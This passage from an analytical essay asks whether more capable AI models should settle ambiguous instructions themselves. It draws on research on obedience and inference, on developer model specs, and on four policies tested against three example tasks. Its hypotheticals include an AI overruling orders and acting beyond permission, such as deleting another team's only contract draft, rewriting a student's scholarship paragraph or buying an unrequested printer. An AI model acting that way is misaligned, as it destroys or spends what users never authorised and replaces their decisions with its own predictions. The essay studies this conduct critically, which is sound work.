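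CIGAsk also ignores the stakes, which are part of the expected-cost rule. Its bonus is the same whether a wrong guess would be trivial or disastrous, so it trains a model to recognise ambiguity but gives it no more reason to ask before deleting a folder than before choosing a date format. Developers could correct this by making the penalty for a wrong guess depend on the harm it would do, but they would need training tasks with realistic estimates of that harm.

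## Should a more capable model fill more gaps?

Training can teach a model to recognise a gap, but developers and users still have to decide how many gaps it should settle by itself. One argument holds that this latitude should grow with capability:

1. More capable models infer intended meaning more accurately.
2. Greater accuracy lowers the expected cost of filling a gap.
3. Nothing else that rises with capability offsets this saving.
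4. So the more capable a model is, the more gaps it should fill without asking.

Premise 2 follows from the expected-cost rule. If p is the chance of guessing right and L is the loss from a mistake, the average loss from guessing is (1 − p)L, which falls as p rises unless L rises too.

Test results mostly support premise 1, since models with more parameters are usually better at identifying what a speaker means. But most of those tests supply the candidate meanings and the facts needed to choose between them. A model working for a real person also relies on assumptions about what matters to her and how she expresses it. If those assumptions are wrong, inferring what she wants can be worse than following her instructions literally.

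### When inference beats obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when a robot, their word for any autonomous system, should overrule an order. At each step a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Every action has features, such as the price and length of a flight, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them:

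value(a) = θ · φ(a)

Here φ(a) lists the features of action a, and θ holds the weights she gives them. She knows θ, but the robot has to infer it from her orders. She tends to order the best action but sometimes makes mistakes:

P(she orders a) ∝ exp(θ · φ(a) / β)

When β is small she nearly always orders the best action, and when it is large her orders are almost random.

An obedient robot does whatever she orders. An inferring robot estimates θ from all her orders so far and takes the best action given that estimate. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best inferring robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better if she ever makes mistakes. It does at least as well because always obeying is one of the policies available to it, so its best policy cannot do worse. It can do better by correcting her mistakes. For example, if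 a traveller has chosen direct flights forty times and then orders one with two stops at the same price, the robot can infer a slip and book the direct flight.

The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something she values. For example, the robot might assume that she cares only about low prices and short journeys. If she then orders a slow, expensive flight because her sister is on it, no weights on price and travel time can explain the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have and could do worse than the obedient robot. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than the obedient one.

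As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first few orders and check whether its model could have explained each one. If there are many it can't explain, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contains similar advice about instructions from operators, the businesses that build products on Claude. If an airline tells Claude never to discuss the weather, for example, Anthropic wants Claude to assume there is a plausible reason, as a new employee would, even if it can't think of one. Here the reason is probably to avoid seeming to predict flight delays.

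A more capable model can consider more of the things people care about, so it is less likely to miss a relevant feature. But it can't deduce travel plans for the sister that nobody has mentioned. Each order in this theory also names a single action, so the theory covers correcting an instruction, which needs more justification than filling a gap. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

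### Misjudging how a person communicates

A model can also be wrong about how much a person means to convey through her behaviour. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, considered a robot that learns what someone wants by watching her. A *literal* human does what is best for her, while a *pedagogic* human chooses actions that will teach the robot. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching. Both robots infer what she wants from her actions, but only the pedagogic robot treats those actions as deliberate signals.

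In their example, the robot needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Now the robot sees her on the pavement. Starting from even odds, the literal robot gives a probability of one third that the grass is allowed:

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3

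The pedagogic robot gives it zero, because a teacher would have used the grass. If she was only walking to work, that conclusion is far too strong.

The theorem covers any task in which human and robot share the same payoff. Let U(H, R) be that payoff, with H₀ and R₀ the literal human and robot and H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality follows from a definition:

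1. The pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help.
2. The pedagogic human adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
3. The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot cannot help.

So a literal robot that misjudges a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot that misjudges a literal human. The literal robot's worst result is also at least as good as the pedagogic robot's worst. But the literal robot isn't necessarily better on average. Suppose the four payoffs, from left to right, are 10, 5, 4 and 3. The pedagogic robot then scores 5 points more than the literal robot with a teacher and only 1 point less with a literal human, so a designer who expects as many teachers as literal humans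 should choose the pedagogic robot.

The experimental evidence favours the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants knew that a learner would watch their moves and try to work out which colours were safe. The literal robot inferred the safe colours more accurately from people who weren't teaching. It also did slightly better with those who were, though that difference could be due to chance. Inconsistent teaching explains part, but not all, of the pedagogic robot's poor performance. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did.

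Giving the robot a model that predicts people better may not help. Their proof, recast as an office example, uses nine past requests from a manager who sometimes wants files archived and sometimes wants them deleted:

| What she wanted | Wrote "archive" | Wrote "clear out" | Wrote "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archiving | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Deletion | 0 | 2 | 4 |

When she wants deletion, Model A correctly assigns a probability of one third to her writing "clear out" and two thirds to "delete". Model B reverses these probabilities. The models are otherwise the same, and both wrongly assign equal probability to her wanting archiving and deletion. Model A predicts her wording better, making the nine requests four times as probable as Model B does. But when she writes "clear out", Model A gives deletion a probability of one half, while Model B gives it two thirds, which matches the record. Model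 B infers her meaning better because its error about her wording offsets its error about how often she wants deletion.

This is relevant to premise 1 because pretraining rewards a language model for predicting what people write. Better prediction usually comes with better inference, but the example proves that it doesn't have to.

### Assuming that people are rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested one assumption a model might make about a speaker, namely that the speaker is rational. They asked five models to predict people's choices between pairs of gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10, on 9,831 problems that people had already answered. By their definition, a perfectly rational player always takes the gamble with the higher expected value. The table gives correlations for models that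 reasoned step by step before answering.

| Predictions from | Correlation with the rational choice | Correlation with people's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated with the rational choice at only 0.48. The larger Llama model predicted people better than the smaller one, as premise 1 would suggest, but it also overestimated their rationality more. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

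In a second experiment, models saw which sweets someone had picked and judged how strongly each choice showed that the person liked one kind. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97. People also assume that others are more rational than they really are, so a model can infer roughly what a colleague would and make the same mistake.

These models date from 2024, and gambling differs greatly from giving instructions. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models' own decisions generally follow expected utility, but a model can choose rationally without expecting others to do so. If the bias carries over to instructions, a model may assume that a user deliberately left out an exception she just forgot to state.

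Premises 1 and 2 therefore hold on average, but greater accuracy saves money or time only if the model's confidence is about right, because an overconfident model will guess when it should ask. A capable model can reduce this problem by learning how a particular user writes, but only if it acts on what it has learned, which GPT-5.1 failed to do in the building game.

### What else rises with capability

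Premise 3 is the weakest, because several other things tend to change as models improve.

*Stakes* grow because people give better models longer tasks and more access. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that as models become more capable and more widely deployed, "the cost of ambiguity increases". A stronger model's expected loss from guessing can therefore rise even as its error rate falls. A defender of the argument can reply that users caused the increase by choosing bigger tasks, and that the new model should still have more latitude on the old ones. This is a good reply, but it limits the conclusion to cases where the task stays the same.

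A model's errors differ from those of human assistants because a model can repeat the same error across many users. Suppose a million people write "clear out my inbox". If each had a different human assistant and 10% of the assistants misread the phrase, 100,000 requests would be misread. A single model might misread it for only 2% of users, but those 20,000 could all be people whose messages share some feature, such as a law firm's filing system. If courts and clients depend on those files, the same error at every law firm on the same day is worse than an equal number of scattered errors. However, a developer can find a repeated error more easily than a scattered one, and can correct it for everyone at once.

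*Predictability* can fall as accuracy rises. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on how people judge what a model can do. People generalise from a model's answers as they would from a person's, but models have different patterns of expertise. Where people gave more weight to wrong answers, simpler models did better than very large ones such as GPT-4. A good record can therefore lead a user to trust a model on a task it will get wrong. She may also stop checking its work. If a model is right 90% of the time and she catches nine in ten of its errors, 1% of its answers contain an error she misses. If its successor is right 98% of the time and she no longer checks, that figure doubles to 2%. She would be better off with the successor if she kept checking, but she would save less time than if she stopped.

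Shorter instructions could cancel out the gain in accuracy. If an instruction has three gaps and a model fills each correctly 90% of the time, it gets the whole task right about 73% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A better model that fills each gap correctly 97% of the time gets the whole task right about 74% of the time if the user now leaves ten gaps. The user may be happy to type less, but speakers tend to overestimate how clear they are, so she may leave out more than she realises. It is uncertain how much people shorten their instructions, though Anthropic, for example, made a large cut to Claude Code's system prompt.

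A more capable model can guess more safely, but it may also ask better questions, so it need not guess more often instead of asking.

Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim, but a narrower form of the argument still works. Given the same task, instruction and checking, a more accurate and well-calibrated model should settle by itself more questions about what the instruction means.

### Knowing a wish and having permission

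Even in that form, the argument covers only what the person meant. A friend who knows you would lend her your car still asks before taking it. Similarly, a model could satisfy all three premises and still have no right to act, because knowing what someone wants doesn't give it the authority to do it.

One way to represent this is to add a cost A for acting without permission, which the user bears even when the guess is right, as Emily did with her inbox. The expected cost of acting is now

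(1 − p)L + A.

As p approaches 1, the first part disappears and only A remains. If A outweighs the burden of asking a question, the model should ask, however accurate it becomes. Milli and colleagues include no term like A in their theory, so they count it as a pure gain when a robot overrules an order and gets a better result.

Asking for a user's consent would still serve a purpose even if a model could predict her answer perfectly. She often hasn't decided yet, and the question gives her the chance to. She may weigh things differently once she has to choose, or want to consult a colleague whose files are involved. Her refusal also has to count even when the model rates it as unwise.

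The objection is stronger where permission is implied. Under agency law, an agent's authority depends partly on how it reasonably understands the principal's wishes, so a model that infers her wishes more accurately will also recognise more of what she has already permitted. If she has approved the same kind of purchase every month for a year, she may not want to be asked again. But a model's prediction that she would agree if asked does not itself give it permission, however capable the model is.

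### How institutions fill gaps in contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in employment, where an employer can't list everything a worker should do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour. Both can differ from what people value. An ideal contract would specify the right behaviour in every circumstance, and economists call this a *complete contingent contract*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that human contracts are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. According to *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), attempts to write complete contracts produce complex and strange ones.

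Incomplete contracts work because people interpret them using outside institutions, such as courts, trade customs and social norms. A contract to empty an office's bins might not mention a box of papers beside one of them, but the cleaner knows from custom that the box isn't rubbish. If the cleaner throws it away, a court or manager can decide who should pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that could reproduce the reasoning people use to connect a particular contract to these institutions.

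Their proposal suggests that a model's latitude to fill gaps could come from shared custom rather than its private predictions of the user's wishes. Both parties could have expected what custom supports, while a model acting on its own predictions may surprise the user even when they are accurate. This partly answers the worry about predictability, but customs for AI agents are still new. For example, an office may have no settled view on whether an agent can tidy a shared folder.

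### What Anthropic and OpenAI prescribe

Developers' published rules could become one source of shared expectations. Anthropic wants Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so substantive edits would be too liberal. When fixing one bug, Claude should point out others it notices but not necessarily fix them. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but Anthropic also counts needless questions on simple tasks as a failure.

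Sometimes Claude can satisfy both readings of an ambiguous instruction. In one example, an operator's instructions require formal English, and a user writes in French. The operator may have wanted English whatever the user's language, or may have thought only about formality. If nothing else shows which the operator meant, Anthropic suggests that Claude reply formally in both languages.

Anthropic accepts something close to premises 1 and 2. It says it relies on judgment more than rules partly because Claude is highly capable, and compares this to trusting experienced professionals. It puts limits on premise 3, preferring firm rules where errors are severe enough to make predictability critical. It also treats permission separately from understanding. Claude should be warier of an instruction that unlocks behaviour than of one that asks for more caution, and operators can widen or narrow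 what users may change.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models get smarter and take more consequential actions, they must understand human intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what people want.

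*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new document saying that a purely literal model "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed". The passage also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone "really" wants", because it replaces the person's judgment with its own. If a user dictates an angry email, the model can suggest that she might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of her regret as her decision.

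OpenAI thus accepts that capability makes inference more useful, but rejects premise 3 by saying that ambiguity becomes more harmful. By warning about private decisions, it also rejects the idea that an accurate prediction gives a model permission to act. In March 2026, OpenAI gave another reason for keeping explicit rules, which is that intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

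The two companies agree on more than their methods suggest, but their documents don't settle hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. He also regrets that control of side effects is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) warned that a request to clean up a desktop could end with deleted files, and told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about intent.

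These documents also don't prove how models behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) found that compliance with an earlier Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. Their 596 prompts were short text conversations, mostly about everyday situations. They didn't cover agents, where a wrong guess can do the most damage.

### Four policies on three tasks

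A developer could turn these considerations into at least four policies:

- *Literal by default*: do what the words say, and look beyond them only when they don't determine an action.
- *Purposive by default*: do whatever best serves the purpose of the request.
- *Free inference about meaning but not about authority*: work out what the person meant from all the evidence, but act only within what she has permitted.
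- *Latitude set by reversibility*: guess freely when the user can undo the action, and ask when she can't.

Three examples can show how each would handle a request. A finance manager writes "delete the old drafts". The folder holds five of her team's budget drafts from last year and an equally old contract draft that belongs to the legal team. The drive keeps no copies of deleted files. A student asks for help with the flow of her scholarship essay, but one paragraph doesn't answer the essay question. An office manager writes "get more toner by Friday". The usual £60 cartridge is out of stock, a compatible one costs £75, and a new £240 printer would save money within a year. The shop accepts returns.

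| Policy | Deleting drafts | Editing the essay | Buying toner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal by default | Deletes all six drafts | Smooths the transitions and ignores the weak paragraph | Buys the £75 cartridge |
| Purposive by default | Deletes the drafts and other clutter | Rewrites the weak paragraph | Buys the printer |
| Meaning but not authority | Deletes the five budget drafts and mentions the sixth | Smooths the transitions and points out the weak paragraph | Buys the cartridge and mentions the printer |
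| Reversibility | Asks first, or moves the drafts to a holding folder | May rewrite the paragraph in a copy | May buy the printer, since it can go back |

The literal policy is the easiest to predict, and it avoids the printer. But a model that follows it destroys another team's contract and still has to guess how many cartridges to buy. A more capable model does hardly any better under this policy.

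The purposive policy benefits most from capability but is also the riskiest, because it doesn't limit the shortcuts a better model finds. For example, the student might win the scholarship with a paragraph she didn't write, even though the application may require her own work.

The reversibility policy is the safest for the drafts, but it requires no permission when someone can undo the result. The office manager can return the printer only if she notices it in time, and even then she has to pack it up. OpenAI lists reversibility as one of several considerations, along with keeping actions proportionate to the objective and avoiding bad surprises.

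Separating meaning from authority gives the best results on the essay and the toner, and it is closest to what both companies prescribe. It is less safe on the drafts, because the manager may have wanted to keep the final budget draft. A model that acts when it is 95% sure she didn't would destroy a draft she wanted one time in twenty. A rule from the reversibility policy solves this. The model should also ask before an irreversible action unless it is nearly certain of its reading, or choose a reversible substitute such as the holding folder.

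Under this combined policy, a more capable model would more often work out which drafts the manager meant without asking her. Its permissions would stay the same until she expanded them, perhaps after watching it work for a few months.

What someone means and what they permit are not always easy to separate, because people usually grant permission through the same words that express what they want. "Get more toner" authorises some spending without naming a limit. The model has to infer that £75 is acceptable when the usual price is £60, and it could use similar reasoning to justify buying the printer. It therefore needs stronger evidence to conclude that she has permitted something unusual than to decide which cartridge she meant. Barrett and Gorsuch disagreed about how much stronger that evidence should be in the babysitter example, and making a model more capable doesn't settle the question.
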